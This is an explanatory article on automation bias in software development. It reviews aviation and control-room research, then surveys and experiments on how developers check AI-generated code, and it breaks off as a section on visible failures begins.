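# Automation bias in software development: how reliance on generated code changes developers' checking

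## What is automation bias, and how do developers check generated code?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline pilots, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, power plants and military command. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research center, describes harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

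The idea of automation bias reached software development when AI tools began to write code. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a GitHub figure that more than 92 percent of developers use such tools, and describes programming as having shifted from writing solutions to evaluating and curating them.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the term by the errors that result when people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make a commission error when they act on wrong output from the system, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

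A small example shows both. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an AI tool for a function (a named, reusable piece of code) that decides whether a discount code is still valid, and the tool returns this:

```
def is_valid(code, today):
    return today < code.last_day
```

The function returns true when today's date is before the code's last day. But under the shop's terms, a code works through its last day, so the comparison should be "on or before", and anyone who shops on the final day will lose the discount. A developer who accepts the function without checking the terms makes a commission error. If the shop also gives employees codes that never expire, the function will crash on them because they have no last day. A developer who overlooks this case because the tool didn't mention it makes an omission error.

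The two kinds of error are harder to tell apart here than in a cockpit, where an alarm either sounds or stays quiet. A developer who clicks "accept" once lets in the wrong comparison and also overlooks the missing case. Both faults are silent defects, meaning errors in code that runs and passes the available tests, as long as nobody has written a test for the last day or for a staff code.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable. It is closely related to automation bias, which concerns what a person decides rather than how much they monitor the system.

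### Control rooms and cockpits

Much of the worry about coding tools repeats an argument from the early 1980s about chemical plants and flight decks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who think human operators are unreliable and so automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machinery and taking over when it fails.

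Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder both to monitor a system and to take over from it. Laboratory work on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a feel for the current state of the plant, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop this. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

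The half-hour limit on watching dials has little direct bearing on programming, because a plant operator watches a live process, while a developer can stop, reread a line and run it again. The point about knowledge applies better. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, observes that in ordinary programming, a person who does not understand the code cannot get far in changing it. When a tool writes the change and the automated tests pass, that barrier is gone, and a reviewer can approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it. Bainbridge also advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but the discount function's error appears on only one day.

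Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency worsens performance. Forty people flew a simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine caught a constant share were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine varied.

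When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was, so the failures were easy enough to see. Detection suffered when steady automation was combined with other work that needed attention. A developer who answers messages or fixes a different bug while a tool writes code is in much the same position.

The cockpit experiments of Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues shifted the focus from monitoring to decision-making. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes one of them in full. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these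 events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always correct but the aid could be wrong.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Skitka's discussion section puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but the averages work out to 59 percent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

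The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students who used it guessed 81 percent on average. People can underestimate a tool's reliability and still rely on it when they shouldn't.

Professional pilots did no better in a related trial, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the crew-alerting display showed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

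Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction affected either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify had no reliable effect. Teaching them about automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

People may follow an aid despite contrary evidence in plain view because they never look at the evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of attention moving away from the automated task and from information that could contradict the aid. They found both in novices and experts, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals.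 They also concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a little stronger than Skitka's results support, since one kind of training reduced one kind of error by about a third.

The attentional account attributes automation bias to limited attention rather than simply to too much faith in AI. If this account is right, a skeptical developer who is busy with other tasks may miss the same defect as an enthusiastic one.

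### Completion, chat and agents

Programmers use three broad kinds of AI tool, and each leaves them a different amount to check.

A completion tool predicts the next few words or lines as the developer types and shows them in the editor. The developer accepts them, edits them or keeps typing. The developer is still writing the program and sees each piece as it arrives. A chat assistant takes a request in ordinary language and replies with a block of code, often with an explanation. With a basic chat assistant, the developer then copies the code into the project, and so has to at least decide where it goes.

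Given a goal, a coding agent plans the change, edits files, runs commands, tests its work and tries again when something fails, with little step-by-step direction. Some agents stop for a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before an action such as deleting a file. The developer receives a finished change that may span many files and may not have watched the agent make any of it.

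Before the experiment on silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One contrasted the old back-and-forth of copying and pasting with OpenAI's agent Codex, where "you ask it one shot and it does it". Another described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and moving on without reading the code.

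### From request to merge

Developers can check code through tests and code reviews before it goes into a product. A test is a small program that runs other code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to the rest of the team. In a code review, someone other than the author reads those changes and comments on them, usually in the pull request. Merging adds the changes to the project's main code, from which the company builds its product.

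Here is how the discount function might travel if the developer used an agent. A person could catch the last-day error at every stage.

1. The developer types a request: "Write a function that tells whether a discount code is still valid." The wording does not settle what happens on the last day. Anyone who compared it with the shop's terms would notice, before any code existed.
2. The agent proposes a plan and perhaps asks permission to edit a file. The developer can ask how it will treat the last day, and can also check whether the shop already has a function that does this job.
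3. The agent writes the code. The developer can read it and ask whether "before" is the right comparison.
4. The agent writes two tests, one with a code that has a month left and one with a code that ran out a month ago. Both pass. The developer can look at what the tests cover and see that neither comes near the last day.
5. The developer can try the function by hand, with the date set to a code's last day or with a staff code.
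6. The agent drafts a description for the pull request, and the developer can compare it with what the code does.
7. A server runs the project's tests again and a colleague reviews the change. The colleague can read the code, run it or ask the author to explain it.
8. Someone presses the merge button, and can still ask what evidence there is that the function is right.

After that the next person to check is a customer.

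The eight chances to catch the mistake are less independent than the list suggests. The tests in step 4 came from the same system that misread the request, and a test based on that misreading will pass code that shares it. The description in step 6 has the same problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a review process with several AI agents, warns that authors are prone to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions without verifying them, and that a mistake there can mislead each later stage, including the choice of reviewer. A colleague who sees passing tests and a tidy description may feel that most of the checking has already been done.

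A developer using a completion tool skips the plan and sees the code one line at a time. A developer using chat usually has to run the tests. The steps from the pull request onward are the same no matter which tool, if any, wrote the code.

### How researchers measure checking

Verification effort is the time and work a developer spends checking whether code is correct, by reading, running, testing or questioning it. Much of this work happens in the developer's head, so researchers infer it from related things they can record.

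| Measure | What researchers record | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long a developer spends on code before accepting it | A long gap may hold careful reading or none: one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest on the screen, and for how long | People can look at a line without taking it in |
| Tests run | Whether and how often a developer runs the code or its tests | A test that never touches the faulty case counts the same as one that exposes it |
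| Acceptance rate | The share of suggestions that a developer accepts | Acceptance is often provisional: *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a finding that developers ultimately keep only 52 percent of AI suggestions |
| Seeded defects found | How many errors a participant finds among those that researchers put in on purpose | It captures the result and not the effort, since a person can check hard and still miss |
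| Self-report | What developers say about their own effort and confidence | People misjudge both: Skitka's students reported equal effort with and without the aid |

Self-report deserves particular suspicion, since it is the easiest measure to collect from thousands of people. The pilots who shut down an engine on one message, and then wrote that one message was not enough, were presumably sincere, but their answers did not match their actions. Recorded activity can also mislead. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that a user can keep prompting and approving while paying only shallow attention, and that a user who touches nothing for several minutes may be reading closely. They therefore collect several of these measures at once and check whether the results agree.

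Seeded defects have a large advantage over the other measures because the researchers know what errors the developers should find. A study that records only time or acceptance can show that developers checked less, but not whether they checked too little.

### Why accepting code is not yet bias

Overreliance means relying on the tool when it is wrong and a reasonable check would have shown the error. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called this misuse and distinguished it from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means relying on the tool as much as its accuracy, the stakes and the effort of checking justify.

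By that standard, a developer who accepts code without reading it may be doing nothing wrong. Skitka's experiment supports this, though people usually cite it for the opposite point. Despite all those errors, the aided students scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the students without an aid. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who obeyed it blindly would have beaten the average unaided student. Blind obedience is a decent policy if the twelve resulting errors mean late radio calls, but a terrible one if they mean crashes.

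Developers appear to reason in roughly this way, at least by their own account. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a group that included some non-programmers, who said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. One would not use output directly for a high-priority task but readily accepted it for a trivial one. Another checked a system's work at first and stopped "once I know it is doing a good job".

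Checking less after a run of good results can be a sensible response to experience or the start of complacency. It is sensible if the remaining checks still match how often the tool actually fails and how much harm a failure would do. Developers seldom know either, so the two are hard to tell apart.

We can call an acceptance biased, then, only if we know that the output was wrong, that evidence against it was available, and that the person would probably have caught the error without the tool's influence. The cockpit experiment was designed to establish all three. The gauges were on the screen, the students knew they were accurate, and the unaided group showed how easy the events were to notice. Developers have no such gauge for code. They have to produce the evidence by reading or testing, and even careful people miss many defects in code written without AI. If most participants in a study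 miss a seeded defect, that may show only that the defect was hard to find.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of letting AI systems do most of the programming, describes automation bias as accepting AI suggestions without the scrutiny that developers would give a human colleague's code. To test for this difference, a study needs to compare how the same developers check both kinds of code.

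## Do developers check generated code less than code written by people?

In laboratory studies, developers do not check generated code less. Reviewers who think an AI tool wrote a piece of code look at it for longer than reviewers who see the same code without that label. But in one of the largest surveys of working developers, only about half of the respondents fully agreed that they always check generated code before adding it to a project. Surveys seldom include the same question about code written by people, so they can show that developers skip checks but not that AI is the reason.

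### The same code under two labels

An experiment that compares generated code with human-written code mixes the effect of reviewers' beliefs about the author with the effect of differences in the code itself. Generated code might attract more attention just because it is longer or oddly written. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by using only human-written code and telling reviewers that an AI tool had produced some of it.

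The researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organizations in two European countries. Most were software developers, and the group averaged seven years in the industry. Each person reviewed four Python files presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes for each. The files averaged 77 lines and came from two popular open-source projects, in versions from before October 2021, so that no modern AI tool could have written the code. The researchers marked seven passages in the files to measure, from two to 25 lines long.

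Two of the four files had a passage labeled as AI-generated. The editor highlighted the passage, and a comment above it named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that each passage was labeled for some reviewers and unlabeled for others. They also told reviewers that their imaginary company allowed CodeForgeAI as long as developers labeled its output, which implied that a colleague had written the unlabeled code.

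An eye tracker recorded fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds, during which the reader takes in what is at that spot, and the total fixation time shows how long someone spent on a passage. A saccade is the jump from one fixation to the next. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest scanning or skipping, so Khojah and colleagues used jump length to measure thoroughness.

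Reviewers spent longer on the labeled code, and the gap grew as the code became more complex. Without the label, six lines with nested conditions took about 15 seconds on average, and the label added roughly five seconds, or a third. The label added 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on a 25-line passage. It made little difference on short, simple passages, such as a five-line temperature conversion that followed the same pattern as the functions around it.

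The researchers estimated the overall effect with a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between passages, and for the order of the files. The label's effect on fixation time was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.09 to 0.56. Since the interval excludes zero, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on saccade length was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10. With or without a label, the average saccade was about 85 to 110 pixels long.

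Khojah and colleagues concluded that reviewers gave labeled code more time but no more thoroughness. This conclusion relies heavily on saccade length, the distance the eyes jump between fixations. Someone who reads a function line by line twice doubles the fixation time but leaves the average saccade length unchanged, and most people would call the second reading thorough. The researchers themselves cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

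The study does not show whether the extra seconds helped, because the researchers did not measure how many defects participants found. They had seeded defects in the files to make the reviews realistic, but they told participants that they would not assess performance.

Besides identifying the code as AI-generated, the label highlighted the passage and included a one-sentence prompt describing what the code was supposed to do. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said in interviews that they had used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code, which takes time even for a reviewer with no opinion about AI. A label with only the words "AI-generated" might have had a smaller effect.

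Twenty participants said they judged all the code by the same criteria. The other twelve changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and its style to be poor, so they read for readability and consistency. Those who distrusted it expected code that ran but did the wrong thing, so they traced the logic. In the discount function from the previous section, a reviewer who trusts AI might tidy the variable names and leave the last-day error in place.

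One test manager with six years' experience said they paid little attention to AI code unless they had time to spare, but the eye tracker showed that they spent more time on the labeled passages than on the rest.

Two earlier experiments, both summarized by Khojah and colleagues, are partly consistent with this. In 2024, Tang and colleagues studied 28 developers as they checked and repaired code from the completion tool GitHub Copilot. Those who knew that AI had written the code searched more and switched more often between the code and its comments. In 2020, before chat assistants were common, Bertram and colleagues showed reviewers patches (small changes to existing code) that they described as either machine-made or human. The length of the reviewers' saccades (quick eye movements from one point to another) did not differ significantly between the two. But when reviewers thought a patch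 was machine-made, they shifted their gaze from the code to the tests.

That shift may matter for the newer result, because Khojah and colleagues gave their participants no tests, which left only the code to look at. One engineer said that they would glance at AI code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise "depend on the test cases". In a project with a full set of tests, the same suspicion might lead a reviewer to spend less time on the code. Relying on the tests in this way would be unwise if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

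### What developers say about their own checking

The figure that news outlets have repeated most comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people worldwide who write code or manage developers and had used AI at work in the past year. It asked how much they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Committing code means saving a change to the project's recorded history, usually before any colleague sees it.

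| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

Three-quarters of respondents agreed at least somewhat, and 14 percent disagreed. Sonar (2026) shortened this to "Only 48% Verify It" in the headline of its press release. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* went further, reporting that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code", which applies a number close to 48 percent to those who don't check instead of those who always do. TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* kept the word "always", reporting that fewer than half "always" check.

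Because the statement includes the word "always", a developer who reads every generated change except one-line renamings cannot completely agree with it. In the same survey, 95 percent of respondents said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59 percent called that effort moderate or substantial. The answers suggest that checking is common but inconsistent. Sonar calculated its other headline number, that 96 percent of developers do not fully trust AI code to work correctly, in the same way, by counting everyone except the 4 percent who completely agreed.

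Sonar reported that 38 percent find AI code more effort to review than human code, while 27 percent find it less. It did not link either answer to skipping the check, although ITPro's headline also said that 38 percent skip it because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code. The 38 percent may even be the most careful reviewers, since people who hardly read generated code would have little reason to find reviewing it an effort.

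Sonar sells SonarQube, a product that checks code automatically, and describes itself in the press release as "the trust and verification layer for AI code". Its survey report ends with a chapter on the product and says that SonarQube customers see more benefit from AI than other developers do. Sonar therefore gains from the most worrying interpretation of the survey answers, though this doesn't make the answers false. ITPro also cites a survey by Cloudsmith, in which 67 percent of developers said they actively review code before deployment. Cloudsmith sells a service for managing and securing software packages, so it also stands to gain from worry about unchecked code.

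Sonar's statement covered only code that AI had written or helped to write. Developers who do not always check that code may not always check their own either. Without a matching question about handwritten code, we cannot tell from the 48 percent figure whether AI has led developers to check less.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) are academics with no code-checking product to sell. Their paper, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyzes 506 written accounts from scientists who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Each scientist described one recent task and how they decided that the AI tool's output was acceptable. Many named more than one method.

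| How the scientist judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the data or text it produced | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own expertise or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain the code | 2.8% |
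| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Running code is a weak check on its own. It reveals crashes and error messages but not silent defects, such as the last-day error in the discount function.

The percentages probably understate how much checking took place. The researchers counted a method only if the scientist mentioned it, so anyone who read the code but didn't mention it is missing from the 19.4 percent. This group's testing habits were also weak in general. Only 28.7 percent regularly used unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, and 33.6 percent regularly used code review. Scientists who rarely test their own programs are unlikely to start testing when a chat assistant writes the code.

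The scientists' confidence in their own judgment was not reliably related to how they reported checking the code. It rose with their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. Someone who had only run the code could therefore feel as sure of it as someone who had compared its results with a known answer.

The accounts came from a larger survey of 868 scientists, which O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) had analyzed earlier in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. The strongest predictor of perceived productivity they measured was how many lines of generated code people usually accepted at one time. Scientists who made little use of testing, code review and version control (a record of every change to the code) also tended to report larger productivity gains. The researchers suggest that people may judge their productivity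 more by how much code appears than by how much of it they have validated. A survey taken at one moment cannot establish this, since scientists with easier tasks could sensibly accept longer passages and also finish sooner. If the suggestion is right, people who check code carefully would feel that checking slows them down.

### Where the time goes

If developers check less, it might show up in how they divide their working day. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers the same questions in October 2024 and April 2025. Of the 158 initial participants, 95 answered both times. They rated how using an assistant affected the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more).

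Time spent writing code fell the most. By the second questionnaire, 82 percent of participants said they spent less time on it. Among those who answered both questionnaires, the average for reviewing code rose from 2.93 to 3.16 and the average for testing from 2.52 to 2.77, but neither rise was statistically significant. The researchers then grouped designing, writing and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. The balance shifted significantly toward verification, partly because participants spent less time on creation.

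Review can take up a larger share of the day without each line getting more care. If an engineer used to write for four hours and review for one, and now writes for two and reviews for one, review has risen from a fifth to a third of the time but still takes one hour. If the assistant has also doubled the amount of code, each line gets half the review time it used to. The testing score also counts against the idea that developers have put the time they saved into checking. It rose but stayed below 3, so on average engineers felt that they tested less with an assistant than without one. Some may have had the tool write their tests. Vella and Blincoe suggest that others did not think of evaluating a suggestion as "testing" or "reviewing".

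The averages also don't show how individual scores changed. Forty percent of participants gave reviewing a higher score the second time and 23 percent gave it a lower one. One engineer recalled that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another said they now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. The first account sounds like growing complacency, but it could equally describe someone who had learned which suggestions to trust.

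Activity records from code repositories, the shared stores that hold a project's files and their history, don't depend on developers' memories. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis by Xu and colleagues of open-source projects before and after GitHub Copilot arrived. Core developers, the experienced people who maintain a project, reviewed 6.5 percent more code afterwards and wrote 19 percent less original code. The projects' overall productivity rose mainly because of less experienced contributors, so the people best able to judge the code spent more of their effort on other people's changes. These figures don't measure how closely developers read the code they reviewed.

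Screen recordings come closer to that. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial they ran for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. The trial became famous because tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed, while the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

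The same trial provides some of the better evidence on checking. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of generated code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the tool's suggestions. The researchers estimated from recordings of 44 tasks on which developers could use AI that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of working time. The full set of usable recordings averaged a little over an hour, so 9 percent would be about six minutes per task.

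Six minutes could be enough to read a short change carefully, but far too little for a long one. The figure also understates the total verification effort because it leaves out testing and debugging, which the researchers timed separately. They didn't time how long developers spent rereading their own code in the tasks without AI, so there is no equivalent figure to compare it with. Pull requests from the two conditions looked similar in quality, and developers spent about as long on them after review, so there was no sign that standards had collapsed. The developers who said they read every line were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, so their claim deserves some doubt.

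These were maintainers with an average of five years on their projects, using early-2025 tools. METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks with AI allowed took 18 percent less time among the returning developers and 4 percent less among the new ones, but both ranges of uncertainty include no change. METR thinks a real speedup is likely but considers the data very weak evidence of its size, because many developers now refuse to work without AI or withhold the tasks they most want to use it for. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks.

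The update gives no new figure for time spent reviewing, so the 9 percent describes an earlier way of working. It does describe a change in habits. Some participants often worked on something unrelated while an agent finished, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Divided attention of this kind led people to miss failures in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment.

### Why longer looks at work and skipped checks can both be real

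The eye-tracking studies measure how developers review code after an experimenter has asked them to. At work, developers must first decide whether to review the code at all, and Sonar's question was about that decision. A developer who is very suspicious of generated code when reviewing it can still commit some of it unread when busy.

Suspicion of generated code may even lead developers to skip checks, because it makes each check take longer. Suppose a developer sets aside a fixed amount of time for review, and every generated passage takes 60 percent longer to check than a human one, as the 25-line passage did in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues. The developer will then check only five passages in the time that eight used to take. If the tool has also increased the number of passages to review, the developer must work late, skim or leave some unchecked. The extra time in that experiment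 grew with the complexity of the code, so a hurried developer has the most reason to put off the passages that most need checking.

The laboratory also removed most distractions. Participants had a quiet room, no messages, no deadline beyond the ten minutes and a researcher sitting nearby. They knew that someone was recording their eye movements, which gave them a reason to keep looking at the code. If complacency comes from attention drifting to other tasks, as older research on automation suggests, an experiment with only one task gives it little chance to appear. The result shows how people treat AI code when they have nothing else to do, and it should not be assumed to hold for a developer who has two agents running and a meeting in five minutes.

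The code attributed to CodeForgeAI was also labelled, with a heading, a highlight and a prompt. When a developer accepts a completion halfway through a line, or edits a chat assistant's answer before pasting it in, the code may carry no such label. A colleague who would check generated code more slowly cannot do that without knowing which code was generated. Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they committed, so reviewers on many projects would see a mixture of code written with and without AI.

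The two kinds of evidence also concern different roles. Khojah and colleagues studied reviewers checking a change that someone else had submitted, while Sonar asked developers about their own code before a colleague had seen it. A developer may commit generated code after a quick glance because a review will follow, while the reviewer assumes that whoever submitted the code has already read it. Participants in the eye-tracking study disagreed about whether the developer who had used the tool or the reviewer should verify its output.

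## When developers do check, do they catch the defects?

Developers who check usually miss silent defects. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants working with a coding agent that was sometimes wrong fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). Skipped checks explain few of the misses, because participants did more checking than the experiment required in 65 of the 71 tasks. But much of that checking could not have exposed the error. The result does not prove that AI made participants careless, because reviewers in an earlier experiment without AI also missed about half of the planted defects.

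### An agent that was sometimes wrong

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and 23 of them rated their Python as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks on functions that a gym might use. Participants typed requests, and the agent edited the file directly. A written brief listed the requirements and gave an example, and a separate panel let participants run the function on any input.

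Participants could press a button to run a hidden set of tests, which the researchers called pre-merge checks, and could not hand in a function until it passed. The researchers warned in the introduction that these checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not guarantee that the function met every requirement or handled every unusual case.

The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce. In each of two rounds, it wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect, and one with a blatant defect that made the checks fail and triggered a comment exposing the problem. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions, so they began the second knowing whether they had missed a defect.

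| Task | The agent's silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Class conflicts | Merges two classes when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops members from any class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
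| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The 39 percent is an average over these six defects, so a different selection would change it. It would have been near 75 percent if all six had been as easy to catch as the billing defect, and 8 percent if all six had been as hard as the class conflicts defect. In that hardest case, the agent wrote "at or before" where it needed "before", which is similar to the last-day error in the discount function.

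### Which check would have worked

The billing function works out what each member owes. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version treated a refund like a cancellation and left it out too. Suppose a participant tries three tests, with made-up amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
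| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Only the refund test exposes the defect. The cancelled-charge test is sensible because it checks a rule from the brief, but the faulty function passes it. Rerunning the example in the brief or asking the agent to check its own work might not help either. The refund test is useful only to someone who knows that the answer should be zero and notices that it isn't. That person still has to correct the code and run it again.

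Dissanayake and colleagues traced every task with a silent defect through these steps, using the participants' messages to the agent, their test inputs and their edits. Participants examined a risk related to the requirements in 40 tasks, produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35, recognized the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came about differently, at least one of them through reading the code and editing it by hand. The 71 tasks ended as follows:

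| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for anything in particular | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect without managing to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

More than half of the 43 misses are in the second row. These participants reran an example that already worked, or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs). Another noticed that the supplied example for the tags task never mixed upper and lower case, tried it, and saw the function fail. Both made some effort to verify the code, but only the second had worked out what hadn't yet been tested.

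Programmers had this habit long before coding agents. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that testers design and run more tests that confirm expected behavior than tests that could reveal failures. *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, by Salman, Turhan and colleagues, similarly defines confirmation bias in testers as designing relatively more tests that are consistent with the specification than inconsistent with it. That bias can't fully explain the results here, though, because some people left out the refund test, which would probably count as consistent since refunds are in the brief.

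Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4 percent) in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 (27.8 percent) in the first. They went beyond the required checks about equally often in both rounds, in about 92 percent of tasks in the first and 91 percent in the second. But in the second round they more often examined a relevant risk (63 percent, up from 50) and recognized the defect (54 percent, up from 31). After the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, only the gains in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically significant.

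Part of this may be because participants changed how they interpreted what they saw. In the first round, they had evidence of the defect in 15 tasks and failed to recognize it in four. In the second, they had such evidence in 20 tasks and failed to recognize the defect in one. Learning about a failure may have made them less ready to explain away an odd result. One participant took the first-round results as a sign that there "might be a trap in the questions". The early failures resemble those of the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment, who followed a wrong instruction even though the correct reading was on the same screen. However, the numbers are very small, and participants had also practiced on three tasks before the second round.

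### Confidence says little about detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions (79 percent) in which they had missed or failed to fix a silent defect. These ratings were a poor guide to whether the defect had been fixed. Confidence averaged 4.30 for solutions with the defect fixed and 4.12 for those without in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

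After seeing their first-round results, participants became better at catching defects, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that participants' confidence became a better guide to whether they had succeeded.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative. These averaged 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for the rest. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally gave high ratings did not generally check more than people who gave low ones.

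Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8. The extra time is partly a result of detection and not only a cause, because a person who finds a bug then has to repair it and test the repair. Finding the bug may also make them feel they were thorough. Participants who fixed the defect went without typing for a larger share of the task (62 percent, compared with 43), which fits with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

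### A visible failure may sharpen the next check

In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled an AI tool citing an article that did not exist. They said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The researchers used the blatant defects to test whether such a failure makes people more careful afterwards.

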